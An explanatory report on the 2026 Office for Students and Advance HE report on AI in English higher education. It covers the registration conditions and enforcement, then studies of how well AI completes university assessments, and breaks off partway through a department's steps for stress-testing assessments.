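# Making AI work for students: the 2026 report on AI in English higher education and how to act on it

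## The report, its authors and its evidence

The Office for Students (OfS) and Advance HE published *Making AI work for students* on 11 November 2026. The OfS regulates universities and colleges in England, and Advance HE is a membership body that supports them. The report describes how institutions are responding to artificial intelligence, especially generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that produces text, code or images on request. The OfS issued a short guide alongside the report on how its existing rules apply to AI.

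The findings fall into four areas. On study and teaching, the two bodies conclude that AI helps students who use it critically and holds back those who let it do the reading, research and problem-solving they would have learned from. On assessment, they warn that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the knowledge the work should test. They think assessment without access to AI will often be best. On AI literacy, the knowledge and skills to use AI effectively and responsibly, McVitty's (2026) summary, *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, reports that both staff and students must have it before anyone can use AI well. On strategy and operations, the same summary reports that individuals can easily use AI to work faster, but gains across an institution need a deliberate strategy.

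### A regulator and a membership body

The OfS keeps the register of higher education institutions in England. It sets the conditions that each must meet to stay registered, and it can penalise one that breaks them. As a regulator, it is interested in AI because employers and the public rely on degrees as proof of what graduates know and can do, and a degree doesn't prove this if AI did the work that was marked.

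The OfS also has an advisory role. Its regulatory framework, *Securing student success* (2022), listed "sharing evidence and examples of effective and innovative practice" among its tasks for the sector as a whole, and the new report is part of that work. There are limits on how far the report could go beyond advice. *Part 1 The Office for Students*, in the Act that governs the regulator, defines institutional autonomy to include an institution's freedom to decide what its courses contain and how its staff teach them. In March 2026 the education minister Josh MacAlister said that universities are responsible for their own AI policies, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education* (2026). But because the OfS also enforces the rules, a vice-chancellor who reads that secure assessment will "often be the most effective" kind may reasonably take the remark as an expectation.

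Advance HE has no such powers. It supports its member institutions and sells them development programmes. Its *Operating in the AI-enabled institution* sets out what it offers them on AI for 2026-27, including a flagship programme for pro vice-chancellors, registrars and deans. Its chief executive, Alistair Jarvis, openly connected the project to this work in the launch statement, the Office for Students' *OfS collaborates with Advance HE to conduct research*, saying that the partnership would help Advance HE to build resources and professional learning for its members.

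This matters most for the findings on strategy. Advance HE advertises its flagship programme as a way to move from "fragmented AI activity to coherent, institution‑wide approaches". The report describes much the same problem, with plenty of experiment by individual staff and departments but too little direction from the top. It may well be right, and McVitty, who edits the higher education policy site Wonkhe, says that all of Wonkhe's conversations support the general picture. But Advance HE, one of the two bodies behind the report, sells a programme to address the problem, and readers deciding how much to spend on it should know that.

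### From a white paper to a summer of fieldwork

The government had promised something like this project in its white paper on post-16 education and skills. It pledged to "support the Office for Students to assess the impact of artificial intelligence", particularly students' use of AI in assessments. McVitty, who quotes the pledge, places it among a cluster of "policy micro-initiatives" that most people have since forgotten. The pledge's stated purpose was to protect the integrity of assessments and qualifications, which is much narrower than what the OfS and Advance HE went on to study.

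At the launch, the OfS linked the research to its strategy for 2025 to 2030 and to the roundtables and informal conversations about AI that it had held with staff and students since early 2025. According to MacAlister, it had set out its approach to AI in June 2025. The OfS's *Embracing innovation in higher education* had already reported that clear guidance on acceptable AI use was students' "number one ask". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarising a Financial Times story in *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026), reported that the OfS acknowledged criticism that it had been slow to set clear rules in the four years since ChatGPT appeared.

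The two bodies launched the project on 27 May 2026 and carried out the research between June and September. They used several methods:

- Roundtables, online and in person. As the OfS explained in *Roundtables* (2026), these were open to senior leaders, AI leads, academic staff, students and student representatives. They had finished by 20 July.
- Workshops and "listening events", which McVitty mentions alongside the roundtables.
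- Interviews. Advance HE (2026) planned semi-structured ones, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers, with sector bodies, technology companies and mission groups (associations of similar universities).
- A public online survey, open until 10 July to anyone with an interest in the subject.

The survey had six themes, and its front page, the Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence*, told respondents that they did not have to answer on all of them. Four correspond to the four areas of the report. Another, access and participation, appears in the report in remarks about disabled students and students whose first language is not English. On the last theme, regulation, participants asked for more clarity about how the conditions of registration apply to AI. The OfS says in *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) that it wrote the accompanying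 guide in response.

McVitty gives the fullest count of participants, with more than 300 people from at least 127 institutions, including 91 students or student representatives. The OfS says the report is based on "conversations" with over 300 students and staff, which suggests that this number doesn't include the written survey answers. The two bodies also planned to have a group of sector and AI experts oversee the scope and quality of the work, and they supplemented what people told them with published research.

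The participants came from 127 institutions, but that is an average of only two or three people from each. At least 36 of the institutions contributed no students, because only 91 students took part. The OfS and Advance HE found that practice varies within institutions as well as between them, so two or three people are too few to show what any one university is doing.

*Making AI work for students* deliberately excludes AI's implications for academic research and wider questions about how AI may change the future of higher education. A university that wants a policy on AI in grant applications, or a view on whether three-year degrees will survive, will need other sources.

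### What the conversations can establish

At the launch, Josh Fleming, then interim chief executive of the OfS, called the project "exploratory work". Kathryn Harrison-Graves, deputy chief executive of Advance HE, hoped it would provide a "reliable, evidence-based picture of where the sector currently stands", but its methods are better suited to exploratory work.

Conversations are a good way to learn the range of what people do. The OfS and Advance HE heard from academics who build AI into the design and delivery of their courses, and from others who use it little or not at all. One credible account is enough to show that a practice exists, and an institution that had not thought of it can then consider it.

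They are also a good way to find out students' reasons. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), an article for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, described students who felt under pressure to use AI even when they doubted that it would help them learn. Some wanted to save time in a busy week, and some saw AI as the most reliable way to get a good grade. According to 凤凰网's summary, students often said that some of their peers completed an assessment with AI in minutes and got marks similar to those of people who had done the work themselves. A student can therefore use AI heavily while wishing that nobody did, and an institution that treats every such student as lazy will choose the wrong response.

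The conversations can't show how common a view or practice is among England's students and staff, because the 300 participants weren't chosen at random. Fleming and Harrison-Graves took their figure for how many students use generative AI in assessed work from HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026). HEPI put fixed questions to 1,054 full-time undergraduates across the UK and found that 95% used AI in at least one way and 94% used it to help with assessed work. Sampling error can't be calculated for the roundtables, but in a random sample the size of HEPI's, chance alone would move the 94% by only about one and a half percentage points in either direction. Real surveys also have other sources of error, such as who agrees to answer.

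Words like "frequently" and "many" in the report therefore need some care. When the OfS and Advance HE write that students are frequently unclear about whether they may use AI, they mean that the complaint came up a lot, or that other research supports it. They have no percentage for it. Striking quotations need the same care. One survey respondent remarked that AI had made a kind of assessment "close to impossible". This is one person's judgement, perhaps an expert one, but it became part of the public argument within a week, as Rust (2026) shows in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*.

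Conversations also cannot establish that a practice works, and the report's case studies illustrate approaches without testing them. Fleming and Harrison-Graves write that the University of Bath has made its assessments more resilient with a "two lane model", under which every assessment either takes place in a closed, AI-free setting or assumes that students will use AI. The design is sensible and may have had that effect. Testing it would require comparing assessments before and after the change, or Bath's courses with similar ones elsewhere, and checking whether marks now reflect what students can do.

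Some of the report's firmest statements do not depend on the roundtables. A department can find out whether AI can complete a given assignment by giving it to an AI tool. Establishing whether AI detectors, the programs that estimate if AI wrote a text, are dependable requires controlled tests, and the OfS and Advance HE refer to wider evidence on this question. Checking a claim in the report therefore starts with identifying which kind it is, since the right evidence may lie outside the project.

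Participation was voluntary, and the invitation mentioned AI leads by name, so staff whose job is AI were probably overrepresented. People with a grievance about AI also had more reason to come than lecturers with no strong view and a heavy marking load. Students who sit on committees are more likely to hear of such events than those who commute and work evenings, and the survey and roundtables ran into July, when many students have left campus. Students who get AI to write their essays had little to gain from discussing it with the regulator, even if they were willing to talk about their peers. Institutions had reason to be cautious too, since a senior leader who knows that half the coursework is insecure might prefer to talk about a promising pilot. These effects can't be measured from the published counts, but most of them would make practice look somewhat more deliberate than it is.

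### How much of it was new

McVitty's main complaint was that the conclusions read "as being fairly obvious". The findings were familiar: uneven provision, uncertainty about who is using AI and how, and students who are anxious about declaring their own use while suspecting that others are getting away with more.

Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (March 2026) had described students who submit work they cannot fully explain, under AI policies that do not function in practice. The Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), which works on standards in UK higher education, had found a gap between what institutions had put in place and what students and staff experienced day to day. In *The perfect storm*, it said the main risks to academic standards lay in that gap. Two weeks before the OfS published its report, the House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) had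 reviewed the evidence on learning and assessment for members of the Lords.

Fleming and Harrison-Graves conceded most of the point on the day of publication. After describing how widely students and staff use AI, they wrote that much of this "echoes the existing literature". They found the difficult choices that people described "more revealing". Students worried about cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do the thinking that a task should make them do. Most of the same students also felt strongly that they would need AI skills after graduating and wanted their institutions to teach those skills. Staff had to decide how to respond to both concerns at once.

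This is a fair defence of the method, since a tick-box survey would not easily capture someone who is torn. It is weaker as a claim to novelty, because Advance HE itself had published *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* in April, with the first findings from a survey of 7,000 students by Gow and Illingworth (2026). The student's words in that title already describe the dilemma.

The main change in November was that the regulator published conclusions Wonkhe and the QAA had already reached, and attached a guide to the rules. That makes them harder for institutions to ignore. McVitty partly accepts this, calling it "absolutely the regulator's job" to remind institutions that they remain responsible for quality. McVitty's sharper criticism is about usefulness. Education leaders are already working hard on AI with little money, no roadmap and colleagues who disagree, and they would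 find the "how" much more useful than the "what".

### Four terms used in assessment

The public argument turned almost immediately to assessment. The OfS headlined its press release *Universities should help students develop AI skills while protecting confidence in degrees* (2026), but Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) focused on in-person exams. Six days later, a provost attacked the idea in *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026). A reader needs four terms to follow the dispute.

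A valid assessment shows whether a student has the knowledge and skills that the teacher means to test. For example, a supervised calculation paper is a valid test of whether nursing students can calculate drug doses, but a take-home worksheet is not if a chatbot can supply every answer.

A reliable assessment gives consistent results across students, markers and occasions. If one marker gives a laboratory report 68 and a colleague gives the same report 52, the student's mark depends on who marks it.

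An assessment can have either property without the other. Ten markers might give exactly the same mark to an essay that a chatbot wrote, and that mark would be highly reliable but would be no evidence of what the student knows. A department that replaces essays with oral examinations can be much surer whose knowledge it is assessing, but the marks may not be comparable if each examiner asks different questions of varying difficulty.

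Formative assessment is work that teachers set to help students learn, such as a draft essay that comes back with comments and a mark that does not count. Summative assessment is work whose mark counts towards the award, such as a final examination. A student who gets AI to write the draft loses practice, and one who gets AI to do summative work also misleads everyone who later relies on the degree.

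Coursework often both helps students learn and provides a mark, which is why proposals to replace it meet resistance. Rust argues that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework and going back to traditional exams. An exam in June may give a mark that people can trust, but it doesn't replace the practice and comments that students got from an essay in February.

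## What the regulator requires and how it can enforce it

On 11 November the OfS issued a piece of research and a guide to existing rules, but some coverage made it sound as though the rules were new. Rust quotes the Guardian's summary, that institutions "should return to traditional exams and in-person presentations", but found the word "traditional" only once in the report, in a brief reference to the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments. According to the headline in 凤凰网, the regulator was demanding more pen-and-paper exams. Wonkhe's *OfS has handed SUs a rulebook for challenging how universities handle AI* (2026) picked out paragraphs that students' unions could put to their universities.

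### The report, the guide and the rules

*Making AI work for students* is research and sets no requirements that an institution could breach. The OfS's website lists it under "Independent research", although the regulator did the work jointly with Advance HE. The report's statement that institutions "should develop accessible and robust approaches to assessment" is a recommendation.

The guide's status is less obvious. It sets out how the Office for Students (OfS) interprets its existing rules when AI is involved. The OfS presents it as help for institutions to "consider how they could" use AI to improve students' experience, write policies that reduce the risks and build their own AI capabilities. McVitty, summarising the same guide, writes that institutions "must take steps" to ensure that students become AI literate. These descriptions can both be right, because an existing rule may already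 require what the guide describes. An institution does not break a rule merely by ignoring the guide, but it does need its own account of how it meets the rules, and it would have to persuade the OfS, which wrote the guide.

The rules are the conditions of registration. They set what the Office for Students (OfS), in its 2022 framework, called a "minimum baseline of quality for all", as distinct from the excellence it wants to promote beyond that. Some of what the OfS calls "effective practice" may lie above the baseline, so anyone using the guide to find out what is compulsory should look for the condition behind each piece of advice.

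### What the quality conditions require

Four conditions are most relevant to AI in education. Their current wording took effect in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none mentions AI. McVitty lists the guide's main points without saying which condition each relates to, but this is usually clear.

**B1, academic experience.** The Office for Students' *Quality and standards conditions* requires institutions to ensure that students on each course "receive a high quality academic experience". This includes keeping the course up to date, challenging, coherent and effectively delivered, and requiring students to develop relevant skills. The list is open-ended, so the OfS can apply it to a new technology without rewriting it.

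According to McVitty, the OfS expects students to develop appropriate AI literacy and to learn how AI is used in their subject and industry. An accounting course that ignored firms' use of AI would be hard to call up to date. The expectation covers what students learn and doesn't oblige lecturers to teach with AI. A philosophy department could meet it by having students analyse a chatbot's argument on paper.

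B1 also covers courses that someone else teaches "on behalf of" an institution, even if the institution only grants the award. A university that validates a degree at a partner college therefore shares responsibility for the college's approach to AI.

**B2, resources, support and student engagement.** An institution must take all reasonable steps to give each group of students "resources and support" sufficient for a high quality academic experience and for success during and after their studies, and it must engage with students effectively. Support includes help with understanding and avoiding academic misconduct, so it may be a B2 problem if students cannot find out whether they may use AI in an essay. If a course depends on a paid AI tool, the institution has to consider students who can't pay for it.

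McVitty also reports that the OfS wants oversight wherever staff use AI to give students feedback. This could fall under B1, as part of delivering a course effectively, or under B2, as academic support. Either way, the institution remains responsible for the feedback. The report itself suggests checking the quality of AI-supported feedback and teaching materials and telling students where AI was used.

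**B4, assessment and awards.** Under B4, the condition with the most at stake, institutions must assess students effectively, make each assessment "valid and reliable" and grant credible awards. An assessment is valid under this condition only if students actually demonstrate the knowledge and skills it was designed to test. A ban on AI in the module handbook therefore doesn't make a take-home essay valid if students ignore it. The OfS and Advance HE concluded that an institution usually can't establish conclusively whether a student has followed its AI policy, so a ban is weak evidence that the assessment works.

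Effective assessment is also designed in a way that "minimises the opportunities for academic misconduct" and makes misconduct easier to detect. AI has made detection much harder. Josh Fleming, the OfS's director of strategy and delivery, said that detection software is too unreliable for disciplinary use, according to 凤凰网's summary of the Financial Times story. He thought it better to design assessments in which cheating is not an option. McVitty describes a similar working assumption in the guide, that secure or closed assessment is likely to be most effective.

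Reliability is also at risk, though it has had less attention. B4 calls for consistency between students and over time. If two equally able students write the same unsupervised report and one has a much better AI model, their marks may differ for that reason alone. Next year's models may also raise everyone's marks without anyone learning more. The OfS can judge whether awards are credible by looking at how many degrees of each class an institution grants and how those numbers change, so a jump in first-class degrees could attract its interest before anyone complains about AI.

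**B5 (sector-recognised standards)** requires institutions to ensure that awards are "only granted to students whose knowledge and skills appropriately reflect" these standards, which are published descriptions of what a person with a given level of qualification should know and be able to do. B5 focuses on graduates, while B4 focuses on assessments. A department could be confident about its graduates despite one insecure essay in a degree full of supervised work, but it has little basis for that confidence if most of the final-year marks come from work that AI could do.

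The guide lets institutions choose their methods under all four conditions. The strongest preference is under B4, where Times Higher Education reported that the OfS expects security to involve AI-free testing "in many cases", which leaves room for exceptions.

### Keeping assessed work as evidence

An institution that says its assessments are valid has to be able to show it. The OfS therefore expects institutions, in its guidance on B4 and B5, to keep records of students' assessed work for five years. This expectation was new, and universities objected to the burden and cost.

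The regulator then set up a working group with Universities UK, Jisc (which provides digital services to universities) and two bodies representing administrators and registrars. FE News' *OfS issues further guidance on retaining students’ assessed work* explained that the resulting supplementary guidance lets institutions keep a representative sample of assessed work instead of all of it. Institutions can decide what is appropriate to keep. For example, they need not store large artworks, but can keep records of them and of other practical work.

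Jean Arnold, then the OfS's deputy director of quality, said the purpose was to let the regulator judge whether students "have been assessed effectively" and whether the assessment was valid and reliable. AI makes a stored essay less useful for this because the essay no longer shows who did the thinking, although it still shows what standard the markers rewarded. A set of essays can show more. Academics told the OfS and Advance HE that they often see assignments written in the same style with the same references, and an outside reader might notice that pattern in a well-chosen sample.

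Institutions would benefit from keeping more than the finished work. With the assignment brief, someone can later test what AI could have done with the task. After an oral examination, a recording or the examiner's notes may be the only evidence of what the student knew. If a department decided that coursework was still valid despite AI, a dated note of its reasons will be more convincing than an explanation written after the OfS asks for one.

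### How a case would run

A case can start with the OfS's own data, a report from the institution, or a concern from a student, a member of staff or a students' union. The OfS calls such a concern a notification. It considers what the concern shows about the institution, but does not settle individual disputes. A student who wants a mark reconsidered or a misconduct finding overturned has to use the institution's procedures and then, if necessary, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints.

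A statement such as "My flatmate used ChatGPT and got a 2:1" is therefore of little use to the regulator. A union would come much closer to providing evidence about B4 by sending a list of final-year modules assessed entirely by unsupervised coursework, with the minutes of meetings at which student representatives raised the problem. The union would normally take this material to the university first, which is how Wonkhe intended the guide to be used. That is quicker than an investigation, and if the university fails to respond, the union can add that to its evidence.

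The OfS then decides whether the concern is serious enough to pursue. It may ask the institution for information, and many matters go no further. If it opens a quality investigation, it can send a team of academic experts to examine courses, talk to staff and students and look at assessed work. The team reports its findings, and the OfS decides whether the institution has breached a condition. The OfS must give the institution a chance to respond before imposing a penalty.

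The OfS has several sanctions available:

- It can impose a specific condition, an extra requirement that applies only to that institution. This might be to review every assessment in a department by a certain date.
- It can fine the institution.
- It can suspend parts of the institution's registration, which can cut off access to student support or public grant funding.
- In the most serious cases it can remove the institution from the register.

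The law caps a fine at £500,000 or 2% of the institution's qualifying income, whichever is higher. Qualifying income consists mainly of course fees and OfS grants. A university with £200 million of qualifying income could be fined up to £4 million. A college with £5 million could be fined up to £500,000, a tenth of its qualifying income, because 2% would be only £100,000. The maximum fine is therefore much higher relative to income for small institutions. An institution can appeal against a fine to a tribunal.

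Suspending student support could do more damage than a fine. Most home undergraduates at English universities rely on government loans for their fees, so an institution whose new students couldn't get these loans would have trouble recruiting.

The OfS does not appear to have imposed any of these sanctions over AI. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) described sanctions as "possible" for institutions that fail to meet the requirements, and 凤凰网 reported a threat of fines and other penalties. An ordinary quality case is a better guide to what would happen. The Office for Students' *Monthly update* reported that the University of Northampton had breached three conditions of registration over its computing courses. The OfS required the university to improve the courses and placed it under greater scrutiny. The announcement did not mention AI,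 but a first case about AI and assessment could easily take the same form, with orders to improve and no fine.

The same bulletin covered a recent court defeat for the OfS, which had fined the University of Sussex £585,000 in 2025 in a case about freedom of speech. The university won a judicial review on several grounds, and the OfS decided not to appeal. After that defeat, the OfS has reason to choose its first AI case carefully. It would probably want one with clear facts, such as a course where managers knew that AI could do the work behind almost every mark.

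### From encouragement to warning

The Office for Students took quite a different tone in June 2025, in a statement of its position written by Fleming. It set "no requirement for any particular scale or form of AI use" and encouraged universities and colleges to "try new and interesting things". It said resisting AI would be "a temporary solution with significant opportunity costs". Fleming also accepted that well-intentioned people would make mistakes.

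The statement acknowledged a risk to the credibility of assessments and qualifications. But it listed eight questions that the OfS expected institutions to have considered, and none was about whether AI could complete their assessments. The only question that mentioned assessment was about how an institution was helping staff to "harness the benefits of AI" there.

By November 2026 Fleming was calling AI "a generational risk to the system as it stands". Fleming wanted much greater effort, including more assessment without AI, and urged universities to act before the regulator started looking for problems, 凤凰网 reported.

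The change seems most likely to have come from what the OfS heard over the summer, when students and staff described unsupervised work that AI could complete in minutes. Criticism that the OfS had been slow to set clear rules may also have contributed. Growing use by students is a weaker explanation, because the 2025 statement had already cited HEPI's finding that the share of students using generative AI for assessments rose from 53% to 88% in a year. The further rise to 94% in 2026 was small by comparison.

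The conditions stayed the same throughout. An institution that relied on insecure coursework in June 2025 had the same duty under B4 as it has now, although it could fairly say that the regulator had given it little sense of urgency. The OfS's warning is mainly about assessment. It still sees large benefits from AI in teaching and wants graduates who can use AI well.

Even on assessment, the OfS's tone depended on the audience. On the day newspapers reported the threat of fines, Fleming and Harrison-Graves told HEPI's readers, most of whom work in or around universities, that institutions and academics were best placed to decide how to respond, and that "heavy-handed intervention could constrain innovation". The two messages are compatible if the OfS means to let institutions choose their methods and to punish only bad results, which is roughly how it is meant to act under the law.

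### How far the OfS can dictate assessment

The Higher Education and Research Act 2017, which created the OfS, requires it to have regard to the need to protect institutional autonomy. The definition of autonomy in *Part 1 The Office for Students* covers how an institution assesses its courses, as well as their content and teaching. An OfS rule that half of every degree must come from written exams would conflict with that protection.

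The protection is limited because a duty to have regard to something means weighing it seriously, and the OfS must also weigh other things, including the need to promote quality. A university is free to choose coursework, but it must still make that coursework valid. In practice, the guide changes how fully a department must explain each choice. A six-week project with free access to AI will need a fuller explanation than a supervised exam. A department that sets the exam will easily persuade the OfS that students did their own work, although it may still have to show that the exam tests the right things.

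Universities UK, which represents university leaders, defended this freedom, arguing that different subjects need different approaches. It said that many institutions had already made major changes, including more in-person exams, presentations and oral exams, assessment of how students produce their work, and controlled use of AI. The argument is reasonable, but even if many institutions have changed some of their assessments, a great deal of insecure work could remain, which is the OfS's complaint.

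Others would like the regulator to be much firmer. Earlier in 2026, Villena, a dean at Diego Portales University in Chile, argued in *Verifiable judgment* that the OfS should make AI assessment policy "an auditable condition of provider registration", because institutions can interpret guidance however they like. Villena also wanted the QAA to require a minimum proportion of assessment that students demonstrably cannot delegate, and saw both measures as extending the existing logic of quality assurance to a new situation.

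An auditable condition would make clear to everyone what was required. Inspectors could ask for the policy, check it against a list and act if it was missing. The OfS heard in 2025 that uncertainty about regulation could put institutions off using AI, so vague rules could also hold back innovation. But a policy is easy to write and is weak evidence of what students do. An institution could pass the audit with an excellent policy and a degree assessed mostly through essays that AI can write. B4 already gives the OfS a better test, because it lets the regulator examine whether the assessments work.

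Villena's minimum proportion would be harder to satisfy only on paper, but it would interfere more with how institutions assess, and a single figure would suit some subjects badly. Nursing students already demonstrate much of what they can do in front of a supervisor, while historians have good reasons to want long, independent writing. The QAA could not impose the minimum in England because it no longer has a statutory role in checking quality for the OfS. The OfS would have to impose it and explain why it was setting aside its duty to consider autonomy and its own warning about heavy-handedness.

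Ofqual, which regulates GCSEs, A levels and vocational qualifications in England, has more say over the form of assessment than the OfS does. In April 2026 it issued an advice note on AI to awarding organisations, the bodies such as AQA and Pearson that set assessments and grant qualifications. Like the OfS's guide, the note sits alongside binding conditions. But for GCSEs and A levels, Ofqual decides how much of a grade may come from coursework, and it can reduce that share in a whole subject if coursework becomes too easy to fake. The OfS has to work institution by institution, with thousands of assessments usually set and marked by the lecturers who teach the courses. Some colleges teach degrees alongside Pearson's Higher National Diplomas, so they deal with both regulators and need to check their AI rules against both sets of conditions.

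## Checking which assessments AI can complete

The OfS and Advance HE concluded that students can often complete unsupervised work to a high standard with AI. That conclusion is about the sector as a whole, and a department needs to know which of its own assignments are at risk. It can't tell this from students' stories of peers who finished in minutes for similar marks. The QAA also heard such stories in its focus groups, including one from a student who had worked hard on a piece of work and then learned that friends had spent "four minutes" on theirs. But none of the QAA's participants said that they had used AI for a whole assessment themselves.

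Still, a department can test the claim in these stories that markers accept AI's work and grade it about as highly as students' own work. Researchers began testing it within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

### Early tests, 2022 to 2024

For the first of these, *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution* (2022), Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues had AI write ten submissions for a university physics module, each made up of five 300-word essays. Five markers gave the submissions an average of 71%, the same as the module's average.

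A test at the University of Reading went further by submitting AI answers to real examinations without telling the markers. In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 scripts across five psychology modules, all written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). Some were short-answer papers, with four answers of up to 200 words in two and a half hours. Others were 1,500-word essays with an eight-hour limit. Real students took both kinds at home and could use their notes and the internet. The researchers gave GPT-4 a standard one-sentence instruction, discarded none of its answers and edited them only to remove reference lists.

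Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts (6%) for any kind of poor practice. On average, the AI scripts scored just over half a degree class higher than real students' work, or a little more than five percentage points. Only 16% of students beat the median AI script on their module.

The exception was a final-year module on which the AI scripts did worse than most students. Scarfe and colleagues thought GPT-4's weaker abstract reasoning might explain this, but they had submitted only three scripts for that module and were wary of saying more. This result is poor evidence that final-year work is safe. The study covered only one department. Its staff had little preparation at the time, and markers may be more suspicious now. But a student who wanted to cheat would probably edit the AI's text, which the researchers did not do.

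A study at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, covered far more courses with a less realistic method. For *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions from past exams, assignments and practical sessions in 50 science and engineering courses. They put each question to GPT-4 in eight different ways. The most common of the eight answers was right for 65.8% of questions, and a student could have picked it without knowing anything about the subject. At least one of the eight was right for 85.1% of questions, so a student who could recognise a good answer might have done much better. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 would have passed 89% of the courses on their multiple-choice questions and 77% on their open ones.

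These figures are not real course results, because Borges and colleagues left out projects and used GPT-4 to grade the open answers, which it did slightly more generously than people. The most worrying result for planners is that GPT-4 averaged 69.9% in the largest classes, some with more than 300 students, and around 60% elsewhere. Oral exams and close supervision also cost most in large classes.

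### Tests since 2025

Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues repeated the blind design with all eight first-year mathematics exams at one research-intensive UK university (*Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, 2025). ChatGPT answered the questions in March 2025, and the team copied its answers by hand into 40 scripts, which the markers received mixed in with the students' scripts. The AI averaged 71.1, a low first. The 128 students who sat all eight exams averaged 69.1, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The students took the exams closed-book and under supervision, so the result shows what the university could expect if it let people take the same exams at home.

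The AI's module marks ranged from 86.2 in Multivariable Calculus to 53.8 in Integration, where it lost marks by relying on results that students normally meet in their third year. Walker and colleagues called their figures a "crude lower bound" because they had not given the AI any lecture notes, which a student would upload.

A test of a whole course gave similar results. In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) used ChatGPT to complete 115 pieces of work of all kinds from a semester-long engineering course, with as little effort as a lazy student might make. ChatGPT scored 82.24%, against a class average of 84.99%, and did worst on open-ended projects.

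Results can also differ sharply within one subject. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports physics data in which human markers gave students' essays an average of 66.2 and AI's essays 66.4. For coding work, students averaged 64.3 out of 70 and AI 40.7. A physics department that had tested AI only on coding would have underestimated how well it could do on the essays.

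In all these studies, the researchers had to give the questions to a chatbot themselves. An AI agent, which can operate a browser and carry out a task in many steps, can do that part too. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes demonstrations in which agents logged into Canvas, a widely used online learning platform, found the assignments that were due, took a quiz and submitted written work. These were not graded trials, so they show that an agent can complete the steps but not what marks it would get.

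In February 2026 a company called Companion began selling students an AI agent, Einstein, that it said would watch recorded lectures and complete coursework "while they slept" (Times Higher Education, 2026). Futurism's *AI-bert Einstein* cast doubt on whether the agent could do everything Companion claimed. The agent went offline within days, after the owners of Albert Einstein's name objected to its use. The dispute was about a trademark, and students could still use general-purpose agents for the same work.

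The models on sale in December 2026 are far more capable than those in these trials. The ChatGPT model that took the mathematics exams is 21 months old. Current models work for long periods as agents, search the web, read whole sets of course documents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled professional a day or more. The weak results for code and open-ended projects are therefore the most likely to be out of date. A department should assume that a current model can pass any unsupervised written task it sets, until its own test shows otherwise.

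### Formats that seem safe

Several popular alternatives to the standard essay offer less protection against AI than they seem to. Lecturers may switch to them because they accept that AI can write an essay but expect it to do worse on these tasks.

Reflective writing asks students to describe an experience and what they learned from it. Requiring students to use their own voice does not stop them from faking a reflection, because a chatbot can invent a difficult week on a hospital placement as easily as it can summarise an article. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a course that dropped both its exams, encouraged AI in all work and required reflections in the student's own voice. Its designers were betting that a model could not write these undetected. Research at the Open University found questions about work practice more robust, provided that they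 required evidence of specific examples. The evidence has to be something another person could confirm, such as a log signed by the placement supervisor.

Personal examples have the same weakness. One essay question in the Reading study asked students to find an object they considered well designed, provide a picture and explain their choice. Scarfe and colleagues picked a revolving door, added a photograph and asked GPT-4 to explain why it was well designed. No marker flagged any script on that module. This was the final-year module where AI scripts got low marks, so the question may have been harder for GPT-4, but three scripts are too few to tell. The personal part was choosing the object, and a current model can do that too.

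Recent topics were once an obstacle for AI, because the version of GPT-4 available when Reading ran its study had training data that ended in September 2021. Chatbots can now search the web, and students can upload last week's slides or this morning's news story. None of these trials isolates the effect of a recent topic, but the original reason for expecting one to make an assessment harder for AI no longer applies.

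Online tests with a short time limit may be the worst choice, since AI answers in seconds and the limit mainly affects students who do their own work. AI outscored students on all three of Reading's short-answer papers. According to the think tank Policy Exchange, 78% of the 120 UK universities it asked in 2024 used remote online exams for marks that count (Times Higher Education, *Ban all remote unsupervised tests 'immediately', urges report*, 2026). Only 10% of institutions had online invigilation for all of these exams, and 70% planned to keep using unsupervised ones.

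Making questions harder helps a little. At EPFL, GPT-4's accuracy was 38% lower on "very hard" undergraduate questions than on "very easy" ones, but only 11.5% lower on "hard" questions than on "easy" ones. Students also do worst on the hardest questions, so if a lecturer makes questions hard enough for AI to fail, much of the class may fail too.

HEPI's Josh Freeman warned, in Times Higher Education's *Nine in 10 UK undergraduates now using AI in assessments*, that students can use AI to prepare answers even for a supervised exam if the questions are predictable. They would still have to learn those answers, which an online test doesn't require, but a memorised essay is weak evidence of understanding.

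### Running the review

In 2025 HEPI urged institutions to "stress-test" their assessments against AI. A department can do this on a small scale by copying the design of the Reading and mathematics studies.

1. **List every summative task on the programme.** Record its weight, whether anyone supervises it and which learning outcome it certifies, meaning the specific thing that graduates should know or be able to do. Include small online quizzes. Include tasks that permit AI as well, because Fleming and Harrison-Graves say that these need careful review to check that they test what they should. Mark any outcome that only one task covers.
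2. **Collect what a student would have.** This normally means the brief, marking criteria, lecture slides, reading list and any sample answers. Leave out other students' work and personal data.
3. **Run the task through a current model.** The person doing this should not know the subject, and should have a fixed time, perhaps half an hour. Use the best model that a student could reasonably pay for. Produce about five scripts, starting afresh each time, and keep them all. Choosing the best would test the chooser's judgement as well as the AI.
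4. **Mark the scripts blind among real ones.** Match the usual format, even if that means copying answers out by hand. Tell the markers afterwards, and take the scripts out before they can affect moderation or any student's result.
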